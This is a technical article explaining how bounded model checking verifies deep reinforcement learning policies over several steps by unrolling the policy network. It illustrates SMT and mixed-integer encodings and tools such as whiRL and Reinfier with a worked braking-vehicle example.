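# Bounded model checking of deep reinforcement learning agents by unrolling the policy network

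## Why a policy has to be checked over several steps

Bounded model checking finds errors in systems that change state in steps. The user writes a logical formula that describes every run of the system up to a chosen length, and adds the condition that something goes wrong during the run. A program called a solver then either finds such a run or proves that no run up to that length goes wrong. Computer scientists devised the method in the late 1990s for digital circuits. Since about 2015, they have also applied it to neural networks that control something, such as a cart balancing a pole or the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. The formula then contains one copy of the network for each step of the run, and researchers call writing out these copies *unrolling*.

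### A policy network and its environment

Most of these networks come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward. At each time step, an *agent* observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's rule for picking actions, its *policy*, to make the expected sum of rewards large, usually with later rewards given less weight. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is computed by a *policy network*, a trained neural network that maps what the agent observes to its action.

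An expected sum is an average, so a policy can score very well while failing badly from a situation that rarely came up in training. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) note in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that developers train congestion controllers, the programs that set a computer's sending rate, on an emulated network but expect them to work on the real internet, where conditions differ. More simulation reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them, because each simulated run covers only one course of events.

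A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit adds up the values it receives, multiplied by weights fixed in training, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit outputs its input unchanged if the input is positive and outputs zero if it is negative. Verification researchers call the unit *active* in the first case and *inactive* in the second, and call this state its *phase*. Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function of its inputs, so tools for linear arithmetic can handle it.

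A policy is *deterministic* if the same observation always leads to the same action. Many training algorithms instead produce a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities, which helps it explore during training. Eliyahu and colleagues leave such policies to future work. To check a video-streaming policy of this kind, they trained a version that always takes the highest-scoring resolution.

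Unlike an image classifier, a policy network partly determines its own inputs. Its action changes the environment, and the changed environment supplies the next observation. As Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) put it in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, the output at one time step influences the inputs at later ones.

A system small enough to work out by hand has all of these parts. A vehicle moves towards a wall. Its state consists of two numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v, and each step changes them as follows:

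- next d = d − v
- next v = v + a
- a = 1 − ReLU(7 − d)

The last line is the policy network. It has one ReLU unit, whose input is the distance with weight −1 and bias 7, and an output with weight −1 and bias 1. The network is untrained, and its weights were picked for easy arithmetic. At distances of 7 or more, the unit outputs zero and the vehicle gains 1 unit of speed per step. Below 7, the unit is active and the action is a = d − 6, so the vehicle still speeds up slightly between 7 and 6 and brakes increasingly hard below 6. The action does not depend on speed, so at distance 5 it is −1 however fast the vehicle is moving.

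A run can start with any d in [8, 10] and any v in [0, 1]. A state is bad when d ≤ −1, meaning the vehicle has gone at least one unit past the face of the wall. Touching the wall, at d = 0, is allowed. A negative speed means the vehicle is backing away.

### Checking one decision

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a single evaluation of the network. Kazak and colleagues give the standard form of the question. It has three ingredients: a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. The query is then:

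Is there an input x such that P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) also holds?

The condition Q is usually the negation of the requirement, so any solution is a violation. If the solver finds an input that meets both conditions, the query is *satisfiable* (SAT), and the solver returns that input. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the query is *unsatisfiable* (UNSAT), and the requirement holds for every input that satisfies P. That set of inputs is typically infinite, so testing cannot cover all of it.

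A sensible requirement for the braking vehicle would be that it brakes by at least 1 (a ≤ −1) when the distance is 5 or less. Here P is 0 ≤ d ≤ 5, and Q is a > −1.

An SMT (*satisfiability modulo theories*) solver can settle this. It builds on the older SAT solver, which takes a formula of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the formula true. An SMT solver accepts formulas with arithmetic statements such as x + y < 10 in place of those variables. A common design works in rounds. A SAT solver treats each arithmetic statement as a true-or-false variable and proposes which ones should be true. A second procedure then uses the rules of arithmetic to check whether the proposed statements can all hold at once. If they can, the query is satisfiable. If they can't, the SMT solver adds a rule that excludes this combination and starts another round,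 until it finds a combination that works or none remain.

Such a formula expresses r = ReLU(z) as an "or" of two cases, either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z ≤ 0 and r = 0. The braking query therefore splits into two cases. If the unit is active, a = d − 6, so a > −1 would need d > 5, which P rules out. If the unit is inactive, d is at least 7, which P also rules out. Neither case has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT and the requirement holds. A stricter requirement, that the vehicle never speeds up at distance 7 or less, fails. Its query, with 0 ≤ d ≤ 7 and a > 0, is satisfiable, for instance by d = 7, where a = 1.

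One ReLU unit gives two cases, and each further unit can double the number. In the worst case the solver works through every combination of phases, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives as one reason the plain approach does not scale to large networks. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that handles ReLU constraints directly and delays case splits for as long as it can. They tested it on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks were about ten times larger than those that earlier methods could analyse. The worst case is still exponential, but one-step queries on networks of moderate size became practical.

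### What a single decision leaves out

The UNSAT answer above establishes that the vehicle always brakes close to the wall. It does not establish that the vehicle stops in time, because that depends on the speed it brings along, and the speed comes from earlier decisions. A run from d = 8 and v = 1, written (8, 1), goes like this:

| State | d | v | ReLU(7 − d) | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
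| x2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| x4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | −4 |
| x5 | 0 | −2 | 7 | −6 |
| x6 | 2 | −8 | 5 | −4 |

In the first two states the vehicle speeds up, which is reasonable because the wall is still 7 or 8 units away. At x3 it has covered three units and reached speed 3, and the policy brakes for the first time, by the smallest amount that the requirement allows. The vehicle is still moving at speed 2 when it is 2 units from the wall. It reaches the wall at x5, where d is exactly 0, and is already reversing by then. None of the six states is bad, because the vehicle never passes the wall.

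The one-step query did not show how close this run would come, partly because actions affect the distance with a delay. The next distance is d − v, which does not depend on the action. An action taken in one state changes the speed in the following state and the distance only in the state after that. Checking the distance immediately after a decision therefore cannot show how that decision affects it.

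A stricter one-step check, requiring that no state at all leads to a bad state in one step, fails because it includes states that occur in no run. For example, a vehicle at distance 5 with speed 50 would be far past the wall one step later, but the speed starts at 1 or less and rises by at most 1 per step, so no run has speed 50 before its fiftieth state. To exclude such cases, P would have to admit only the combinations of distance and speed that occur, and determining which ones occur requires reasoning about whole runs.

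In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) use the distinction between step-wise and multi-step methods as one of the main ways to classify the field. *Step-wise* methods analyse a single evaluation of the policy over a bounded set of inputs, while *multi-step* methods analyse the policy together with its environment over a whole trajectory. Their example is a robot that steers by laser distance sensors. A step-wise property would be that the robot never picks "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, even if the sensor readings are slightly off. A multi-step property would be that no run from a given set of starting positions ends in a collision. A robot could satisfy the step-wise property and still violate the multi-step one, for example by turning too late. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can be robust at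 every step, meaning that small disturbances of the input do not change the action for the worse, and still become unsafe over a long run as errors compound.

Most current tools are step-wise. The survey's overview table, dated July 2026, has only three multi-step entries. One uses Lyapunov functions, a kind of stability certificate from control theory, another monitors the agent while it runs, and the third computes probabilities in an abstracted model. Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification the most mature class of tools. They say multi-step verification lags because modelling the environment and reasoning over long horizons quickly become computationally demanding. Multi-step verification also lacks standard benchmarks, which makes its methods hard to compare.

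The table has no entry for bounded model checking, and it classes Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, as step-wise. Both choices are defensible, but Marabou can also be used to check a policy over several steps. The step-wise label fits because a Marabou query consists of one network and one pair of conditions on its inputs and outputs. Unrolling turns a question about a run into a query of this form by placing several copies of the policy network side by side, treating them as one network, and adding conditions that link the copies as the environment would.

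### Bounded model checking and its general formula

Unrolling is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Model checking* means describing a system by its states and the possible moves between them, and having a program check a property against all possible runs. Hardware designers adopted it because a circuit can be described this way. Large circuits are hard to check because every additional bit of memory doubles the number of conceivable states. In the 1990s the leading tools represented whole sets of states at once in a data structure called a binary decision diagram, or BDD. That worked for systems with more than 10^20 states, but on larger designs the diagrams could need more memory than the computer had.

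In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed looking for a counterexample of a fixed length instead of searching over all runs. They wrote a formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a counterexample exists, and gave it to a SAT solver. Their introductory example is a three-bit register. At each step the bits shift by one place and a 0 should enter at the end, so that the register is empty after three steps, but because of a design error a 1 enters instead. Biere and colleagues write out the shift rule for two consecutive steps and add the conditions that the register is never empty and that the last state leads back to an earlier one, so that the run can continue forever. The formula has a solution in which all bits are 1 throughout.

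Bounded model checking could be much faster when there was an error to find. Biere and colleagues took a circuit that gives several users exclusive access to a shared resource, and removed some of the assumptions that make it work. For the version with 15 cells, a BDD-based model checker needed 1,429 seconds to produce a counterexample, while the two SAT-based programs needed about a second or less. For the intact circuit, the SAT-based programs could only rule out counterexamples of the lengths tried. In 2018 the method and its extension from hardware to software jointly received the CAV Award, a prize given at the conference on computer-aided verification, according to *Bounded Model Checking*, a web page at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz.

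The general formula needs four ingredients, and they carry over to a policy network without change.

- The *state* x contains everything about the agent and its environment that the next step depends on. The states along a run are x1, x2 and so on. The *initial set* I contains the states in which a run may start, and I(x) means that x is one of them.
- The *transition relation* T fixes which state may follow which. T(x, x′) holds if the system can go from x to x′ in one step, given the action that the policy network computes in x. The policy network enters the formula here.
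- The *bad-state predicate* B is true of exactly those states that break the safety requirement. If the requirement concerns what the agent does in a state, B can refer to the action as well.
- The *depth* k is the number of states in the run. A run of depth k has k − 1 transitions. (Biere and colleagues count transitions instead, so their bound k corresponds to a depth of k + 1.)

With these, the query reads:

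There exist x1, ..., xk such that I(x1) holds, T(xi, xi+1) holds for every i from 1 to k − 1, and B(xi) holds for at least one i from 1 to k.

For k = 3, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", this is

I(x1) ∧ T(x1, x2) ∧ T(x2, x3) ∧ (B(x1) ∨ B(x2) ∨ B(x3))

The I condition keeps the solver from starting in an arbitrary state, such as distance 5 with speed 50. The T conditions force each state to follow from the one before, so a speed can occur only if earlier actions produced it. The B conditions express the negated requirement, as Q does in the one-step query. If the query is satisfiable, the solver returns concrete values for x1 to xk, which form a complete run that ends in or passes through a bad state. An unsatisfiable result rules out bad states only in runs of up to k states.

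The first attempts to apply this to neural controllers could handle only very small problems. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, checked a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Its activation function contains an exponential and the physics contains sines and cosines, so they used iSAT3, a solver that supports such functions. When they translated the network and physics directly, they could unroll only three steps within the 900-second time limit, and the third took 660 seconds. Special routines that computed the network and the physics as whole blocks cut that to 0.4 seconds and made hundreds of steps possible for a simple property, though Scheibler and colleagues still considered the safety problem unsolved. Rüdiger Ehlers later remarked, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017),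 that the task had already been challenging with networks of 26 nodes. Solvers specialised in ReLU networks then extended what was feasible. In 2019 Kazak and colleagues built Verily on top of Marabou, stated the formula above for deep reinforcement learning policies, and applied it to three published systems that manage computing jobs, video streams and internet traffic. They described Verily as the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning that they knew of. But their reported checks used k = 2, and Eliyahu and colleagues, a group that shared three of its four members with Kazak's, conceded two years later that those checks amounted to ordinary one-step verification. Their own tool, whiRL, unrolled further, with queries of up to ten states, and they found violations in all three of the systems they examined. Later in 2021 Amir, Schapira and Katz, in *Towards Scalable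 Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to whiRL 2.0, which adds techniques for proving that a property holds for runs of any length, which bounded checks alone could not do.

### The braking example as a query

For the vehicle and the wall, the ingredients are short enough to write out in full. A state is a pair x = (d, v), and

- I(d, v) is: 8 ≤ d ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1
- T((d, v), (d′, v′)) is: d′ = d − v and v′ = v + 1 − ReLU(7 − d)
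- B(d, v) is: d ≤ −1

The run computed by hand, from (8, 1) through (7, 2), (5, 3), (2, 2) and (0, −2) to (2, −8), satisfies I in its first state and T at each of its five transitions. No state satisfies B, since the smallest distance is 0, so this is a valid run of depth 6 but not a solution to the query. Starting from (8, 0) does not give a solution at this depth either, because the vehicle moves to (8, 1) in one step and then follows the same run.

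This settles only two of the infinitely many points in the rectangle. From (8, 1), the vehicle came within one unit of a bad state. Starting farther away gives it more room but also more time to gain speed before the policy brakes, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger by looking at the three update rules. For k = 6, the query has twelve unknown numbers, two for each state, and a solver must either find values that satisfy I, T and B together or show that none exist.

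## Writing one copy of the policy network for each step

In the braking query, the policy network is part of the rule for the speed, v′ = v + 1 − ReLU(7 − d). Solvers for neural networks instead need a separate variable for every quantity the network computes in turning an observation into an action. For the braking policy, these are the input z of its ReLU unit, the unit's output r, and the action a.

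- z = 7 − d
- r = max(0, z)
- a = 1 − r

A larger network produces more lines of the same kinds. Each ReLU unit has a weighted sum and a maximum, and each output has a weighted sum.

These three lines describe one decision. For a run of six states, the query repeats them six times, with z1, r1 and a1 in the first copy, z2, r2 and a2 in the second, and so on. The weights and biases are the same in every copy because training is over. Each copy needs its own variables because their values can change between steps. In the run from (8, 1), r takes the values 0, 0, 2, 5, 7 and 5. If all copies shared a single r, the query would admit only runs in which the vehicle takes the same action six times, which would exclude this run.

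The query now has 30 variables, 12 for the states and 18 for the network. The 18 new network variables add no freedom to the search, because d determines z, z determines r, and r determines a.

The six copies can also be treated as one wide network N′ with inputs d1 to d6 (the distances) and outputs a1 to a6 (the actions). whiRL, the tool by Eliyahu and colleagues, presents the problem to its solver this way. Their worked example turns a small network with two inputs and one output into one with six inputs and three outputs at k = 3. No weight connects one copy to another, so within N′ changing d1 affects only a1. The transition constraints link the copies.

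Building N′ as an actual file has drawbacks. Many verification tools use a standard query language called VNN-LIB, which refers to a network stored in a separate file. Its first version assumes a single network with one input and one output, so users who needed several copies had to merge them into one file beforehand. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a solver that has bounded a unit's output in one copy then has no indication that the bound might be useful in another. The merged file also isn't the one that runs in the deployed system, so the result applies to that system only if the merging was done correctly. In version 2.0, the user declares the network once and then declares further copies as "equal-to" the first, each with its own input and output variables.

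### Two exact ways to write a ReLU

The equations for z and a are linear, but r = max(0, z) is not. For an SMT solver, the maximum becomes the same "or" of two cases as in the one-step check, now once per copy:

(zi ≥ 0 ∧ ri = zi) ∨ (zi ≤ 0 ∧ ri = 0)

Because each copy has its own "or", the unit can be inactive in the second copy and active in the third.

Mixed-integer programming is the main alternative. Its solvers accept linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers, and they have no "or". A *binary variable* δ, which can only be 0 or 1, represents the phase instead. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) sets out both encodings side by side. A common version of the binary one needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u:

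- r ≥ z
- r ≥ 0
- r ≤ z − l(1 − δ)
- r ≤ uδ

In the braking example, the bounds follow from the initial set. The first distance is at least 8, so the first action is 1. After one step, d2 lies in [7, 10] and v2 in [1, 2]. The third distance is d2 − v2, which lies in [5, 9], so z3 = 7 − d3 lies in [−2, 2]. In the first two copies z never exceeds 0, so r is 0 and the query needs no binary variable for them. The third copy is the first one whose phase depends on where the run started. With l = −2 and u = 2, and leaving out the index 3, its constraints are

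r ≥ z, r ≥ 0, r ≤ z + 2(1 − δ), r ≤ 2δ

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) shows that this encoding is exact by checking both values of δ.

If δ = 0, the last constraint becomes r ≤ 0. Together with r ≥ 0, this gives r = 0, the output of an inactive unit. The constraint r ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, so a solver can choose δ = 0 only when the unit is inactive. The remaining constraint, r ≤ z + 2, holds because z is at least −2.

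If δ = 1, the third constraint becomes r ≤ z. Together with r ≥ z, this gives r = z, the output of an active unit. Since r ≥ 0, z must also be at least 0. The last constraint, r ≤ 2, holds anyway because z is at most 2.

If d3 = 6, then z = 1. With δ = 0, r would have to be at least 1 and at most 0, which is impossible, so δ = 1, r = 1 and the action is 0. If d3 = 8, then z = −1. In this case δ = 1 is impossible, so δ = 0, r = 0 and the action is 1. If z = 0, both values of δ work, and both give r = 0.

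The bounds have to be correct. With u = 1 instead of 2, the constraint r ≤ δ would rule out r = 2, and the run from (8, 1), which has d3 = 5, would silently disappear from the query. Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding exact but usually give the solver more work. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses the same constraints for networks in a feedback loop with their environment.

### Policies that choose from a list

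The braking policy outputs a number that is used directly in the equation for the speed. Many other policies choose from a list of actions. Their networks output a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. This operation, called *argmax*, isn't linear, but like a ReLU it splits into linear cases, one for each action that could have the highest score.

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, checked a policy that tries to keep a pendulum upright by applying a force of −1 or 1. With q1 and q2 for the two scores, its choice can be written as

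(q1 ≥ q2 ∧ a = −1) ∨ (q2 ≥ q1 ∧ a = 1)

With m actions there are m cases, each with m − 1 comparisons. Requirements on the action take the same form, and Marzari and colleagues call them action-ranking constraints. For instance, their robot picks "forward" when the score for "forward" is at least as high as the scores for "left" and "right".

If q1 = q2, both cases hold and the solver may use either force. The real program always resolves a tie in the same way, usually by taking the first action in the list, so a satisfiable answer can contain an action that the agent would not have taken. An unsatisfiable answer is still valid, because the query allows every real run and a few extra ones. Writing > in both cases would be worse, because a tied state would then have no action and the query would exclude every run through it, possibly including a real violation. If the program takes the first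 action in a tie, using q1 ≥ q2 for the first case and q2 > q1 for the second matches it exactly, provided the solver supports strict inequalities. Ties rarely occur in simulation, but a solver can return any solution, including one with an exact tie.

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) also uses the non-strict version. Its tool, diffRL, uses two copies of a policy for a different purpose. It gives the second copy a slightly disturbed version of the first copy's input and checks whether the action changes too much. diffRL generates a separate query for each forbidden pair of winning actions, and fixing both winners makes each query easier. This took between 6 and 12 queries per property for a video-streaming policy with six bitrates, and up to 210 for a policy with 30 actions. The approach is not feasible for long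 runs, because eight copies of a policy with six actions have 6^8 possible sequences of winners, about 1.7 million. For those, it makes more sense to keep the cases inside one query and let the solver choose the winners.

### Policies that output probabilities

Networks that output a probability for each action usually end in a *softmax*. It turns the scores y1, ..., ym into probabilities by the formula

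pj = exp(yj) / (exp(y1) + ... + exp(ym))

The exponentials in softmax are a problem for solvers that handle only piecewise-linear functions. But all the probabilities have the same denominator, and exp(y) grows with the score y, so the action with the highest score is also the most likely one. If the agent always takes the most likely action, the query can leave out the softmax and apply argmax to the scores without changing which action is chosen.

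The query assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action. Zangooei and colleagues report that network and computer systems commonly switch to doing this after training, so the query describes how those systems run. If an agent keeps sampling its actions, an unsatisfiable answer covers only the runs in which it picks the most likely action at every step. Letting the solver choose any action with nonzero probability would cover the other runs too, but softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so the policy would no longer restrict the run.

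Policies with continuous actions have the same problem. The version of the congestion controller Aurora that Zangooei and colleagues checked outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A positive action raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. They compare only the means, so a mean of 0.2 counts as a small increase, even though about a third of sampled actions would be negative.

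### Tanh units and retrained networks

Aurora's published network has tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Many solvers cannot handle this curve exactly. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced the tanh units with ReLUs and retrained the network. Five years later, Zangooei and colleagues still used a retrained ReLU version. Retraining is necessary because the old weights were fitted to tanh units and would work poorly with any others.

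Retraining means that the solver checks a different network from the original. Both groups point out that their version performs about as well as the original, but average reward reveals little about rare failures. Neither a violation nor an unsatisfiable answer carries over to the original network. Anyone with the original network can feed it the observations from a violation and see whether it makes the same mistake, but an unsatisfiable answer gives no comparable test. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern variants of the published systems, including the deterministic version of the video-streaming policy and a similar version of DeepRM, a program that schedules computing jobs. Training these versions also changed the weights, which applying argmax to the existing networks would not have done.

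The discrepancy disappears if the operator deploys the retrained network. Another option is to keep the original weights and enclose the tanh curve between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. The query then allows every output the real unit could produce and some it couldn't. An unsatisfiable answer therefore holds for the original network, but a satisfiable one may be spurious.

### Policies with memory

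A *recurrent* network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it carries from one decision to the next, so its action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. The agent can then act differently at the same position and speed, which means these two values no longer determine the next step.

If the policy is recurrent, its hidden state h becomes part of the state x. Copy i of the network then takes the current observation and hi, and produces the action ai and the next hidden state hi+1, which becomes an input of copy i + 1. The initial set must specify h1, which is usually all zeros. If the braking policy stored the previous distance, for example, a state would be (d, v, h) instead of (d, v), and the transition relation would gain the equation h′ = d. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) encode recurrent policies this way in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*.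 The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Akintunde and colleagues had earlier used a more roundabout construction that replaced the recurrent network with feed-forward networks that compute the same actions. To get the action after n observations, they built a network that takes all n observations as input and has n hidden layers, one for each update of the hidden state. Because some observations aren't needed until later layers, the network either multiplies all observations by their weights in the first layer and carries the results forward ("input on start"), or carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one at the layer that needs it ("input on demand").

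Both versions are exact, but they repeat work. The network for the eighth action recomputes all the hidden states that the network for the seventh computed. Eight steps therefore need 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36 hidden layers, whereas passing the hidden state along would need eight. For the pendulum policy, which has 16 hidden units, the complete query grew from 273 variables at one step to 4,970 at eight steps with input on demand, and to 11,130 with input on start. This difference makes sense because a raw observation of the pendulum has two numbers and its weighted version has sixteen.

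Hosseini and colleagues compared the two approaches on a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. For one property at five steps, the older construction took 8,649 seconds, while the one that passes the hidden state from each step to the next took 78 seconds.

### How large the query gets

Unrolling a memoryless policy network with n ReLUs to depth k gives n × k ReLUs. Eliyahu and colleagues list Aurora with 48 neurons, the video-streaming policy Pensieve with 384, and their largest network, which optimises database queries, with about 1,500. If every neuron is a ReLU, Aurora has 432 ReLUs at k = 9, Pensieve has 3,072 at k = 8, and the database network would have about 12,000 at k = 8. Eliyahu and colleagues say the tools available in 2021 could handle at most tens of thousands of neurons.

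A mixed-integer version has at most one binary variable per ReLU, so its size also grows linearly, as *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) notes for single networks. The number of phase combinations grows much faster, from 2^48 for one copy of Aurora to 2^432 for nine, although a solver rarely has to check them all.

If the bad-state predicate B refers only to states, the last copy is unnecessary and k − 1 copies are enough. The last copy only computes the action in the final state xk, and that action would affect xk+1, which is not part of the query. Akintunde and colleagues' properties refer only to states. They concern the state after t transitions, which takes t decisions to reach, although the run contains t + 1 states. If B refers to the action, the last copy is needed, as it is for most of the properties that Eliyahu and colleagues checked. One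 of these is that the job scheduler must not choose "wait" when the machines are idle and a large job is in the queue.

In the braking example, an action takes two steps to affect the distance, so at k = 6, a4 is the last action that affects any distance in the query. Since B depends only on the distance, four copies of the network give the same answer as six. Running the policy on d5 and d6 afterwards gives the missing values for a complete trace.

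### What the user gives to whiRL and Reinfier

Nobody has to write the copies by hand. A whiRL user supplies six things, shown here with what they would be for the braking example:

| whiRL input | Braking example |
|---|---|
| The policy network, as a TensorFlow file | The network with one ReLU unit |
| Lower and upper bounds for each network input | d and v each in [−20, 20] |
| The initial set I | 8 ≤ d ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 |
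| The transition relation T | d′ = d − v and v′ = v + a |
| The bad states B (or, to check that something good eventually happens, the good states) | d ≤ −1 |
| The depth k | 6 |

whiRL builds N′ from these and passes it to the solver Marabou. The conditions should be linear or piecewise-linear constraints combined with "and", "or", "not" and "if-then", because most neural-network solvers accept only this form.

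In whiRL, a state is whatever the policy network receives as input, and the braking network receives only the distance, so the speed would have to become a second input with weight 0. The bounds in the second row must include every state that a run can reach. The range from −20 to 20 is wide enough for six states, but the run from (8, 1) reaches a distance of 22 in its eighth state, so these bounds would exclude that run from the query at k = 8.

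Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, present a tool called Reinfier that takes a network and a short script. The script language, DRLP, borrows its syntax from Python. They designed it because they found logical formulas hard to read and the programming interfaces of existing solvers poorly suited to reinforcement learning. In DRLP, x stands for the inputs of all copies and y for their outputs, with one row per copy and numbering from 0. A script for the braking example would look roughly like this, with the distance in column 0 and the speed in column 1:

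```
@Pre
[[-20, -20]]*k <= x <= [[20, 20]]*k
[8, 0] <= x[0] <= [10, 1]
for i in range(0, k-1):
    x[i+1][0] == x[i][0] - x[i][1]
    x[i+1][1] == x[i][1] + y[i][0]
@Exp
for i in range(0, k):
    x[i][0] > -1
```

The part after @Pre contains the bounds, the initial set and the transition relation. All its lines must hold at once unless the user specifies an "or", for example by writing `orange` instead of `range`. The loop produces one set of transition constraints for every pair of neighbouring states, so the same script works at any depth. In its bounded check, Reinfier starts at k = 1 and increases k, unrolling the network and the script each time.

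The part after @Exp is the property that should hold, here that the distance stays above −1, whereas whiRL takes the condition for a bad state. A user who copied d ≤ −1 from whiRL into @Exp would be checking whether the vehicle is always past the wall.

DRLP can also generate several queries from one script. The user gives a list of values to a variable whose name starts with an underscore, and Reinfier checks the property for each value. Reinfier can also search for the value at which the answer changes. For the braking vehicle, this could be the highest starting speed at which the property still holds.

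## Linking each step to the next

Transition constraints tie each state to the state and action before it, so that the six copies of the braking network describe a run. Without these constraints, each copy accepts any distance, and a solver could choose x1 = (8, 1) and x2 = (−5, 0) and report a violation at k = 2, although no vehicle can get from the first state to the second in one step.

In the braking example, every transition adds two equations. For the first one they are

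- d2 = d1 − v1
- v2 = v1 + a1

At k = 6 there are five transitions and therefore ten such equations. Each of the six copies of the network adds three more, which makes 28 equations for 30 variables. This leaves two variables free, d1 and v1, as it should, because the system is deterministic and the starting state fixes everything after it. Counting equations is a quick first check, since a forgotten one usually leaves a third variable free.

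Transition constraints (T) connect the output of one copy of the network to the input of the next. In a one-step query, P restricts only inputs and Q only outputs. A multi-step run also needs constraints that relate outputs to inputs, so a solver that accepts only input ranges cannot handle it. Eliyahu and colleagues add T to P, which then constrains outputs as well, and note that Marabou and many other solvers accept this. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python interface that lets users add any linear constraint to a query containing one or more networks.

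The VNN-LIB 2.0 format of Roy and colleagues also allows constraints across copies, but it has variables only for values inside the networks, and the braking network does not take the speed as an input. The speed can be eliminated here because it equals the distance covered in a step, v1 = d1 − d2. Substituting this gives d3 = 2d2 − d1 − a1. With distances 8 and 7 and action 1, the next distance is 14 − 8 − 1 = 5, as in the run computed by hand.

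### If this action wins, then

When a policy picks from a list, the next state depends on which output has the highest score. Suppose the vehicle had two actions instead of one number, "brake" with score q1 and "accelerate" with score q2. An obvious way to write the transition is

- if q1 ≥ q2, then v′ = v − 1
- if q2 ≥ q1, then v′ = v + 1

This has a flaw. On a tie both conditions hold, so v′ would have to equal v − 1 and v + 1 at once, and the query loses every run through a tied state. The "or" form used earlier for argmax avoids the problem, because one true case is enough. A mixed-integer program gets the same effect from two binary variables with δ1 + δ2 = 1:

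- if δ1 = 1, then q1 ≥ q2 and v′ = v − 1
- if δ2 = 1, then q2 ≥ q1 and v′ = v + 1

Constraints of the form "if this binary variable has this value, then this linear constraint holds" are called *indicator constraints*. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use them to check VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot once per second on how to avoid another aircraft. The state contains the other aircraft's relative altitude h, the pilot's own climb rate c, the time τ until the two are no longer horizontally separated, and the previous advisory. If the winning advisory is to climb and the aircraft is not yet climbing fast enough, the pilot accelerates upwards by some amount b, and

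- h′ = h − c − b/2
- c′ = c + b
- τ′ = τ − 1

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 22.5 feet per second and another aircraft is 129 feet below it. If the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity (b = 8.05 feet per second squared), then one second later the gap is about 110.5 feet and the aircraft is sinking at 14.45 feet per second. If the climb rate already complies with the advisory, b is 0. The advisory also becomes part of the next state, where it determines which of nine networks computes the next decision, so the query also needs implications that encode this choice of network.

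Some implications have to specify that nothing changes. In the job scheduler DeepRM, starting a job removes it from the queue and takes up resources, while "wait" must leave the queue unchanged. Eliyahu and colleagues include both rules. Without the rule for "wait", jobs could vanish from the queue or appear in it whenever the scheduler waits.

### Histories that shift and counters that fall

The congestion controller Aurora bases its decision on a history. Its input covers the ten most recent choices of sending rate, with three statistics for each: a latency ratio, which compares the delay with the lowest delay seen so far, the ratio of packets sent to packets that arrived, and a latency gradient, which shows whether the delay is growing. That makes 30 numbers. After each decision the oldest entry drops out, the other nine move up by one place, and a new one joins at the end. If s[1] to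 s[10] are the values of one statistic, oldest first, the constraint is

s′[j] = s[j + 1] for j = 1, ..., 9

On the run from (8, 1), a braking policy that takes the last three distances as input would receive (8, 7, 5), then (7, 5, 2), then (5, 2, 0).

The shift determines 27 of the 30 inputs of every copy after the first, so eight copies have 240 inputs but only 30 + 7 × 3 = 51 separate values. Eliyahu and colleagues found that this helps their tool scale because it leaves fewer states to explore. The extra equations add little computation because, according to Wu and colleagues, Marabou's preprocessor merges variables that it identifies as equal.

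The three new numbers are harder to determine. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the network's output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry, but none of the three statistics they list is a sending rate. The effect of a rate change on delay and loss depends on the link's capacity and on other users' traffic, and the state contains neither. The shift therefore tightly constrains the old entries but leaves the new one almost unconstrained.

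The video streamer Pensieve also has histories, of download times and throughputs for past chunks of video, and they shift in the same way. Its remaining inputs include the resolution of the last chunk, which must match the previous copy's choice, and the number of chunks still to come, which falls by one per step:

c′ = c − 1

As a side effect, this counter prevents a run from returning to an earlier state, even if everything else in the state repeats. This matters for properties about what eventually happens.

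### What the environment may choose

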